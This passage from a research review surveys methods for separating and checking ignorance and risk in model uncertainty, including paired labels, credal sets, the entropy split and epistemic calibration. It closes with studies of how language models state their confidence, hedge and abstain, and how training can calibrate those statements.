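| 10 labels | 0.088 |
| 50 labels | 0.026 |
| Ensemble of eight, no repeated labels | 0.308 |

Two labels per image did as well as an ensemble of eight networks. A second test used about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labeled for emotion by ten people. The error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two and 0.041 with ten. The last figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because ten labels per image also define the "true" risk.

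The images with the highest share of ignorance mostly showed objects that people could easily identify despite close cropping or unusual angles. Those with the highest share of risk were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures. One was an apparently clear photograph of a person holding a cat, but the labelers had disagreed about it.

Johnson and colleagues compared each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error. They also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the center of each image. The last method in the table combines paired labels with SNGP, a network design that accounts for an input's distance from the training data.

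| Method | Stated variance | Actual error | Stated variance, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Original evidential method | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Paired labels | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Paired labels with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance stayed the same. The variances estimated from paired labels rose with the error. The first network trained on pairs was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, at 93.6% compared with 93.9%.

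Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to text. They trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". A statement may have a low probability because it is false, or because there are many other true things to say. To separate these cases, they divided the statement's probability by its probability after the model was shown the same statement as someone else's answer. The ratio is close to 1 if the model has learned the digit. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, "That's the number six" had a ratio of 0.29. Discarding answers whose ratio was far from 1 left fewer false statements than several standard filters did. The ratio can't exceed 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, but here it sometimes did, occasionally reaching about 10,000 on malformed answers. The method's guarantees therefore hold only to the extent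 that the model is calibrated on pairs of answers, and this calibration is difficult to achieve when the answers are whole sentences.

In another experiment, a model imitated experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would have sent the model across the lake at random. Training on pairs of expert routes around the same patch let the model detect that it was missing information, and a filter based on the ratio then kept only routes that avoided the lake.

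### Credal sets: the range without the weights

A credal classifier reports a credal set for each input. The most direct way to build one is to take the range between the lowest and highest outputs of an ensemble, which is 10% to 90% for scan A and exactly 50% for scan B. Outputs of 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 10% would give the same range as scan A, even though three of the five models agree on 50%. A supporter of credal sets can reply that the number of models giving an answer depends on how the developer produced the models, so it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

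Hofman and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that replaces the single prior with a set of priors and updates each one separately. Suppose two people have different priors for a coin's chance of heads, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 2), with means of 20% and 80%. After five heads in ten flips, their estimates are 35% and 65%. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, they are 49.7% and 50.3%. The range of estimates narrows as data accumulate, and readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior.

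Images labeled by many people can also be used to test credal sets, by checking whether a set contains the proportions of people who chose each label. On CIFAR-10H, Hofman and colleagues found that methods whose sets contained these proportions more often also produced larger sets. The size of the sets matters too, because a set containing every possible distribution would always pass this test but would be useless.

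In tests on ImageNet, deep ensembles and a credal method called CreRL both clearly outperformed a single network at detecting images very unlike the training data. The best methods included some that report distributions and some that report credal sets. Hofman and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a test in which models withheld their least certain answers. The way developers built the ensemble seemed to matter more in that test than the form of the report.

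### When all the models are wrong

Models can agree and still be wrong, especially if they share a design and training data. Johnson and colleagues trained several methods on a curve with both broad and fine variation. Even with a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method for fitting curves) both missed the fine variation while reporting little uncertainty.

The same thing can happen with a coin. Suppose the three candidates are still 10%, 50% and 90%, but the coin lands heads 30% of the time. After 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the Bayesian puts nearly all the weight on 50%, because that candidate fits best, and reports almost no ignorance about an estimate that is 20 points off. Ahdritz and colleagues note that the usual Bayesian guarantees require the truth to be among the candidates, which is often difficult or impossible to check.

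One reply is to include more candidates. A flat prior over every possible bias would have led to an estimate close to 30%, but for images nobody can write down a prior that is sure to include the truth. A better reply is to test the models against repeated labels. Higher-order calibration can test any second-order report, including one from an ensemble, and the two tables above show what such a test can reveal.

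Critics also object that the prior largely determines the answer when data are scarce, which is when a report of ignorance matters most. After one coin flip lands heads, a flat prior gives a 67% chance of heads on the next flip, while a Beta(50, 50) prior gives 50.5%. Bayesians accept this but note that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. They can also publish the prior so that others can try different ones. Ensembles have no explicit prior, but the network's design and training settings play a similar role, and their effect is harder to see.

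### Scarce labels and expensive models

Repeated labels are often unavailable, since an outcome such as a patient's recovery happens only once. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limit inherent in the task. They see more promise where many people can label the same image, or where a small model learns from a large one that can answer repeatedly. The large model's answers reveal its own probabilities, which may be wrong.

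Repeated labels also measure how people label, which may differ from the truth. If two doctors overlook the same fracture, their agreement makes the scan look free of risk. If neither knows the answer and their guesses differ, the disagreement counts as risk, even though a specialist might settle the question. Hofman and colleagues treat the labelers as part of the process the model is meant to predict, and do not account for the labelers' own ignorance.

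Even where people can label an image more than once, the money spent on repeat labels could have bought labels for new images. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open the best balance between the two. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with k, the number of labels per image. With ten classes, two labels can form 55 combinations if their order doesn't matter, while five can form 2,002. Johnson and colleagues suggest that for large models it may be enough to collect pairs for fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that follows the main one.

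Ensembles need no extra labels, but training several large models takes a lot of compute, and distillation reduces only the compute needed to run them. Dropout takes less compute, though its distilled version did worst in the CIFAR-10 comparison above. Developers of language models can also avoid training several models by polling existing ones.

Ensembles help partly by making better predictions. Hofman and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did clearly better than a single network that picked the examples it was least sure of. But ensembles that picked examples at random matched that network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from greater accuracy rather than from their measure of ignorance.

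## Whether ignorance and risk can be separated and checked

Dividing uncertainty into separate numbers for ignorance and risk is useful only if the numbers measure different things and someone can check whether they are right. Critics have questioned whether either condition holds. Much of the dispute is about the entropy split, the standard formula for calculating the two numbers.

### What the entropy split measures

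The entropy split counts only 0.28 bits of the blank coin model's 1 bit of uncertainty as ignorance, and the other 0.72 as risk. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a model with no data should get the highest possible ignorance score. Instead, the highest score goes to a model that allows only two possibilities, a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one, even though ruling out every other bias takes a lot of knowledge. They conclude that the ignorance term measures conflict among the candidate probabilities rather than lack of knowledge. The two-headed and two-tailed coins conflict as much as possible, while many of the biases that the blank model considers are close to 50%.

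The ignorance score can also change when a distribution moves but stays the same width. A flat distribution from 30% to 70% has 0.04 bits of ignorance, but one from 60% to 100% has 0.07 bits.

One defense is that these are correct answers to a narrower question. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, interpret ignorance as regret, the extra loss a model incurs compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. For a Bayesian model scored by log loss, the ignorance term equals the model's expected regret under its own beliefs. So 0.28 bits is the correct figure for the blank model's expected extra loss on one flip, though "ignorance" is a broad name for it.

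The risk term is harder to defend. A coin's risk doesn't depend on how many flips a model has seen, yet the blank model reports 0.72 bits of risk both for a two-headed coin, whose true risk is 0, and for a fair coin, whose true risk is 1. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasingly large portions of two data sets. In three of four cases, the reported risk started high and fell as the training set grew, so some of what was first reported as risk was ignorance.

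Methods also divide the same uncertainty differently. In another test, the classifiers learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and were then given shapes closer and closer to squares. An ensemble counted most of the growing uncertainty as risk, as one would expect for borderline cases. A Laplace approximation, which builds a distribution around the weights of a single trained network, counted most of it as ignorance.

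### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the separation on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods and compared them on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution that the entropy split can divide. For each of these, they measured the rank correlation between its ignorance and risk estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

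On ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so models have fewer of them to learn from. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

No method was best at everything. These are the results on ImageNet:

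| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detect mildly corrupted images | Mahalanobis method best |
| Predict where human labelers disagree | Nearly all methods similar, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46; Mahalanobis near 0 |
| Predict which answers are wrong | Original evidential method and posterior networks best, but their classifiers were less accurate |
| Withhold the least certain answers | Nearly all methods similar |
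| Give calibrated probabilities | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling did well |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far a network's internal signal for an image lies from the signals for the training classes. It had a lead when tested on the same kind and strength of corruption it was trained on, but the lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence with a single number fitted to held-out data.

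The Mahalanobis score fails to predict human disagreement, so it contains little information about risk, which makes it useful for separating ignorance from risk. Its correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore recommend combining specialized estimates instead of splitting one distribution.

However, estimates of ignorance and risk can be highly correlated even when the split has worked. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between true risk and true regret on the repeatedly labeled images of CIFAR-10H. If a model makes most of its errors on images that people also find ambiguous, even perfect estimates of the two will be correlated.

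In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took real inputs from 13 data tables and generated the outcomes from known random processes. This let them calculate how much risk there was at each input and how much ignorance the training data should leave, and compare the estimates with those values. The true quantities had an average correlation of 0.42, and for fifteen of sixteen methods the correlation between the estimates was within 0.15 of the true one. This was a less severe problem than Mucsányi, also a coauthor of this study, had reported in 2024. The correlation between the estimates exceeded the true one by more when ignorance also included the model's own systematic errors.

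The estimates were only moderately accurate. Across 17 methods, rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for risk. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both, and an evidential network was among the worst. Every method tracked the spread of plausible answers better than it tracked its own expected excess error, which also depends on how far its prediction is from the center of that spread.

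Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position* (2025) that errors a model doesn't account for make it overstate risk and understate ignorance. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve misses in a regular pattern, but a model that considers only straight lines will treat the misses as noise.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a stricter standard than low correlation. Each estimate should follow its own true quantity and not respond to changes in the other. In one comparison, a pretrained network failed badly because its ignorance estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the risk. The correlation for a network trained from scratch was 0.312.

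### How a new input turns risk into ignorance

Even a perfect separation of ignorance from risk depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose two mints supply equal numbers of coins, each stamped with a mint mark. One mint's coins land heads 90% of the time and the other's 10%. A model that isn't given the marks, and gets only one flip per coin, will learn after thousands of coins that heads comes up half the time. More flips of new coins won't change that figure, so the model reports 1 bit of risk and almost no ignorance.

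The model now also receives the mint mark as an input. The old records don't include it, so the model has to learn each mint's rate from the beginning. If it starts with a flat distribution for one mint's rate and is given that the two rates average 50%, its reports change as follows.

| What the model has | Total (bits) | Risk | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many flips, no mint marks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
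| Mint marks, but no flips recorded by mint | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Mint marks and many flips from each mint | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Adding the input turned 0.28 bits of risk into ignorance, although the coins did not change and the model's probability was still 50%. More data then removed the ignorance and some of the remaining "risk". A hospital would see the same effect if it added a blood test to a model that had used only scans.

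Different definitions of ignorance give different results even for the model in the first row. Higher-order calibration, which compares a reported distribution with the true probabilities in a group of inputs, would require this model to report 0.53 bits of ignorance, because it treats two kinds of coin alike. If ignorance is instead defined as the uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, the model has none. A developer who reads "no ignorance" may conclude that the model can't improve, even though recording one more fact about each coin would halve its uncertainty.

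### More than two quantities

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the vocabulary itself causes this kind of confusion. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for the rarity of an input, the variance of predictions and the information an observation would give about a model's parameters. They have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ, so two terms are not enough to distinguish them.

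Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in a decision as the loss expected under the model from the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data are expected to lower that loss. It depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the new data are collected.

The share of a model's expected loss that comes from ignorance depends on the loss function. For the blank coin model, learning the coin's bias would remove 28% of the expected log loss and 33% of the expected squared error. It would remove 50% if the loss counts wrong guesses, since the model guesses wrong half the time and someone who knew the bias would be wrong a quarter of the time. Data collection also matters, since in the mint example, flips without mint marks would teach the model nothing more.

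The entropy terms also only estimate how unlimited data would change the model's uncertainty. The blank model predicts that its uncertainty will fall by 0.28 bits. With unlimited data, it would fall by 1 bit if the coin has two heads and not at all if the coin is fair. The prediction is correct only on average across coins, with every bias equally common. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that such estimates can be highly inaccurate when data are scarce.

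They nevertheless found the ignorance term useful for choosing which examples to label next. Using it produced better models than using total entropy, even in settings where total entropy better estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty. They attribute this to the ignorance term tracking how much a model will learn about its parameters from the next few labels, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time. They recommend dropping the two-part vocabulary and estimating the effect of a specific, limited amount of new data.

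*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) keeps a single formula and adds a bias term that compares the model with an outside reference. The variance and entropy terms still describe the model's uncertainty.

### Epistemic calibration

Arthur Hoarau's *Can we trust our models?* proposes a way to check second-order reports with ordinary labels. A classifier is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that get the same second-order distribution, the share of positive outcomes equals the distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, where errors for narrow and wide distributions with the same mean can cancel out.

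Hoarau restates the condition so that the variance appears in it. Let r be the share of positive outcomes in a group, m the mean of the reported distribution, and p a probability drawn from that distribution. The model is epistemically calibrated if the average squared gap between r and p equals the variance of p. This is meant to show whether the reported ignorance matches the real error. But the average gap works out as

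E[(r − p)²] = (r − m)² + Var(p).

The variance is on both sides of the condition, so it cancels and leaves only r = m. For a batch of fair coins, a model that reports Beta(1, 1) for every coin passes, and so does a model that is certain each coin has a 50% chance of heads. The test can therefore show that the mean is wrong for cases with a given spread, but not that the spread is wrong.

Hoarau also proves that an epistemically calibrated model's spread adds no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. That holds for a single outcome, but the spread would still affect the forecast of a second coin flip once the first is known.

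To measure how far an ensemble is from epistemic calibration, a tester takes these steps:

1. Group the test cases for which the ensemble's members give similar sets of probabilities.
2. Find the share of positive labels in each group.
3. For each member, square the gap between that share and the member's average probability in the group, and average the results over the members.
4. Subtract the average variance that the ensemble reports in the group, and drop any minus sign.
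5. Average over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

The method doesn't need the true probabilities, but it assumes that a group's share of positive labels can stand in for them, so it can't tell a group of fair coins from an even mixture of 90% and 10% coins. Grouping also requires a lot of data. In a test with 10,000 cases, where Hoarau knew the true answer, the estimate was most accurate with about 200 groups. Groups that are too broad average away some of the members' disagreement, so the measured error doesn't always indicate a wrong mean.

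Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure on artificial data with two overlapping classes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did worst among the methods the test is designed for. Its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50.

For CIFAR-10, Hoarau compressed the images and set ten yes-or-no tasks, one for each class. Dropout and deep ensembles had errors of about 0.01, and the random forest had an error of about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had almost no error on nine tasks but an error of 0.24 on the tenth, recognizing trucks. These differences are useful for finding unreliable predictions, but they don't show which method reports the right amount of ignorance.

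### Unfamiliar inputs as a substitute test

Most benchmarks check whether a model reports more ignorance on out-of-distribution inputs. This requires a second set of inputs but not the true probabilities. But Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible detector of such inputs depends only on how common an input is in each set, not on the labels or the model's errors. For example, a coin painted an unusual color is easy to detect as unfamiliar, even though the paint may not affect how it lands.

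One study compared fourteen methods on data sets with repeated human labels, which made it possible to estimate the regret on each input. It ranked the methods by how well their ignorance estimates identified inputs with high regret, and again by how well those estimates detected unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. Across eight image data sets from fields such as microscopy, the typical correlation was 0.21. On photographs of faces labeled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

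Wizgall and colleagues found that the answer depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. They trained models on white wines and tested whether the models' ignorance estimates could pick out red ones. Red wines are chemically far from white ones, so measuring distance from the training data distinguishes them with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then repeated the test with red and white wines that were equally far from the training data.

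| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Network with a Gaussian process output | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |

The two Gaussian process methods gave the most accurate ignorance estimates in the direct comparison. The detection ranking largely agreed with that comparison when all the wines were used, but not when the wines were matched, where the ensemble came first. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of matched wine apart scored 0.954, so there were still differences to detect.

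A good detection score therefore doesn't show that the reported ignorance is accurate on ordinary inputs, where most decisions occur.

Direct tests also have limits. The results of Wizgall and colleagues cover only predictions of quantities. They also depend partly on how the outcomes were generated, although the best and worst methods were the same under all three kinds of generating process. Paplhám and colleagues' tests measure regret against human labels rather than against the truth.

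### Evidence that an imperfect split is useful

Defenders of the split can reply that an inaccurate estimate can still improve a decision, as the work on choosing examples to label shows. They can also build the two estimates from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this for models that predict human-readable concepts before giving an answer. It estimates ignorance from the variance of an ensemble and learns to estimate risk from the ambiguity of the data. The ignorance estimate tracked the model's mistakes, while the risk estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. Where human disagreement was available for training, the risk estimate tracked it. Correcting the concepts with the highest ignorance estimates also had a different effect from correcting those with the highest risk estimates.

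This is good evidence that two estimates can carry different information, but there is only weak evidence so far that having both improves decisions. When Hofman and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which examples to label, total uncertainty consistently did better than ignorance alone on two tabular datasets and at least as well on CIFAR-10. In Paplhám and colleagues' tests, even selecting examples by true regret generally gave worse choices than using standard scores such as entropy.

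A fair test of separating ignorance from risk needs a task where the separation could help. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) suggests one condition: the estimate that is better suited to a task in theory should perform better on it. For example, risk estimates should predict disagreement among annotators better than ignorance estimates do. The paper also warns that ignorance estimates can vanish as networks grow, so that total uncertainty follows risk.

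Paplhám and colleagues provide a more demanding test, in which a model may decline to answer and has to limit both its average loss and its average regret. They prove that the best rule declines when

(1 − λ) × risk + λ × regret

is too high, with λ between 0.5 and 1 depending on the limits. At 0.5, the rule needs only total uncertainty, and at 1 it needs only regret. Between them, it needs both, so a model with two good estimates should do better than a model with one.

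On most of the experimenters' data sets, ranking the inputs by total loss or by regret gave nearly the same order, so a single perfect score would have done almost as well as two. The rankings clearly differed on two data sets, where the best combination of a method's two estimates typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate. These gains may be overstated, because the experimenters used the test data to choose how to weight the two estimates.

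Stronger evidence would come from new data sets with many labels per input, where some inputs have high risk but low regret and others have low risk but high regret. Experimenters would need to keep the trained model fixed, choose the decision rules' weights on separate data, and show that a rule using both estimates leads to better decisions than the best rule using only one.

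## Language models that state a single confidence

Chatbots rarely give users separate estimates of ignorance and risk. They give an answer, sometimes with a single statement of confidence such as "80%" or "I think", and the user must decide from that how much to trust the answer.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

In an example from *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model gives 1961 as the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra to make a "splash piece". The correct year is 1969. There are four common ways to find out how confident a model is in such an answer.

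Token probabilities are the most direct source of a model's confidence. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one. If it gives "1961" a probability of 40%, that figure can serve as its confidence in the answer. But the figure measures how likely the model was to write those characters at that point, and other wordings, such as "in 1961" or "around 1961", take a share of the probability. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because every option has a single label. Developers of many commercial models don't release token probabilities.

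Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires no such access. If a model answers the question 20 times, with some randomness in its output, and gives 1961 in 12 of them, its confidence in 1961 is 60%. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) group answers that mean the same thing before measuring agreement. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a misconception that it repeats every time scores 100%. Although the repeated answers resemble the votes of an ensemble, they all come from one model and show only its first-order probabilities.

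A stated confidence is easier to get, because the model writes a percentage next to its answer. Alternatively, the user can show the model its own answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. Either number may differ from the other measures of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities across four models.

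Hedges such as "perhaps" or "it is likely that" fit most naturally into conversation, but they don't correspond to fixed probabilities. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

### What "80%" leaves out

A stated confidence is already a report about the model's own answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to second-order judgment in psychology, where a person evaluates a decision they have just made. But the stated confidence is still a single probability that the answer is correct, with no range around it.

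A model might answer "yes, 80%" both when asked whether a fair ten-sided die, numbered 1 to 10, will land on 3 or higher and when asked whether an obscure painter was born before 1900. The first 80% reflects the known odds of the die, while the second reflects the model's limited knowledge of the painter.

Researchers mostly test stated confidence on factual questions with one right answer, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. Users can tell this from the question, so a calibrated percentage may be all they need to decide whether to look something up. Forecasts, diagnoses and ambiguous requests are harder, because the percentage could reflect either the model's ignorance or uncertainty inherent in the question. A range or a stated reason might help in those cases.

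### From 2022 to 2024

Researchers began studying the confidence that language models put into words in about 2022. In that year, Lin, Hilton and Evans asked a model for percentages, then fine-tuned it to make those percentages better calibrated. Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models have internal signals of uncertainty, which can be well calibrated before a model is trained to be an assistant. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had models list several candidate answers with a probability for each. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidences were too high and fell in a narrow range.

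*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counted 53 papers on the subject by 2025, most of which used numbers instead of words. Its own tests of five commercial models found calibration errors of up to 44%.

### Overconfidence in reasoning models

These studies usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins by confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. A model that states 90% confidence for every answer and gets 60% of them right has an error of 30 percentage points.

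A low calibration error doesn't mean the confidence is useful. If the same model stated 60% every time, its error would be zero, but the confidence wouldn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, here the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. For this model it would be 0.5.

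Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all from around the start of 2025. They often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers across five sets of questions. They looked well calibrated on older, easier questions, but not on graduate-level science or SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

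Language models may do well on easy questions even if their stated confidence barely tracks their accuracy. A model that always states about 90% confidence will look calibrated on questions it gets right 90% of the time, but will be about 50 points overconfident on those it gets right 40% of the time. Mei and colleagues found this pattern, with correlations between accuracy and calibration error ranging from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. The correlation would be near zero for a model whose confidence followed its accuracy.

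They also varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. On the graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error rose much more. Averaged over all the questions, longer reasoning improved calibration, so the problem is confined to questions where reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. That makes sense for factual recall, since a model that never learned a year can't work it out by reasoning longer and may only produce more arguments for a guess.

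The experimenters gave a model the earlier reasoning in a new session and asked it to find flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude. In the Serra example, the reviewing model flagged the earlier reasoning as relying on rough biographical guesses, and confidence in 1961 fell from 75% to 20%.

A model's stated confidence can depend on the response format as much as on the question. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so the model should not be certain that it is in the blue one. Across 300 such stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it could choose words like "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when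 it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The model gave its rating without first giving an answer, so a 5 could have meant that it was sure the story left the question open. The test also covered only one model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then found 20 internal features that made the model more likely to use uncertain words. Suppressing these features removed all its hedges, while suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. They concluded that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty has to override it. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words and 30 of the 82 errors in abstaining, but only 1 of the 241 errors in numbers.

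### Whether hedging words track internal confidence

Chatbots often fail to hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

A model's "perhaps" may not mean what a person's would, but it could still be informative if the model used it at about the same level of confidence every time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each sentence in an answer, they collected more answers to the same question and had another language model check which of them contradicted the sentence. They took the share that did not contradict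 it as the model's internal confidence in the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given phrase, such as "I think", to get the confidence level for that phrase.

These averages predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same set with an error of 8 to 16 points. On questions from a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. It rose from 11 points to 26 for GPT-5, but only from 8 to 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

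One reason is that the same word tended to go with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. If "I think" means 90% on easy trivia and 60% on hard trivia, a reader who learned its meaning on the easy questions will overestimate the model's confidence on the hard ones by 30 points.

Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from one set to the next, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With models like these, readers can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "perhaps".

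These results depend on treating agreement among repeated answers as the model's true confidence. A model that repeats a misconception every time but hedges it would be scored as hedging badly, although the hedge would be a more accurate signal than the agreement.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models do this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions they had converted to multiple choice. They first measured each model's confidence without letting it abstain, then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

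Confidence from token probabilities predicted when GPT-4o would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%. Adding stated confidence improved the predictions further in all four models, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

GPT-4o did not abstain very efficiently, however.

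| GPT-4o on 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | – |
| Option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

By declining to answer some questions, the model lost more than half its right answers, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 64% to 69%. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Answering only the 434 questions with the highest token probabilities would therefore probably have led to far fewer mistakes. The prompt may have contributed to the poor result, since it said that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

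To test for causation, the experimenters changed the internal signals of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the signals over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model responded to new questions. Without this change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the new questions. The strongest shift toward low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest shift toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

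This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but that may not be only its confidence in the answers. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the signal they added may contain some inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, but that movement is almost the same as abstaining less.

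In a final test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. GPT-4o adjusted in the right direction but remained too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it still abstained about half the time. Other models weighed their confidence against the threshold differently, so the same instruction can produce different behavior.

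### Training models to state calibrated numbers

Developers can train a model to state more accurate confidence by giving it examples to copy. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer each training question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then checked how often answers at each level of agreement were correct. If answers with 60% agreement were right 40% of the time, the model learned to state about 40% confidence for them. After training, it needed only one run to state its confidence.

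On grade-school math problems, the calibration error fell from 75 points to 4 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with little change in accuracy. The gains were smaller in subjects the training had not covered. The error fell from 23 points to 18 on medical questions and from 33 to 20 on legal ones, but rose from 10 to 18 on questions about common misconceptions. Training a model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right did not generally improve the percentages it stated.

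Reinforcement learning takes a different route and rewards the model for its own attempts. Rewarding only correct answers gives it no reason to state an honest confidence. A method called RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer at 20% earns only −0.04. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

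p² − (c − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it states c = p, and is then p². Because p² is higher for likelier answers, the model also has no reason to choose a bad answer just to be sure of its confidence. But like the Brier score on its own, this reward doesn't distinguish ignorance from risk.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied this and four similar methods to Qwen3-8B, training on math problems. The first three columns of results are averages over eight sets of math problems, and the last is an average over eight sets of general questions. Calibration errors are in points.

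| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
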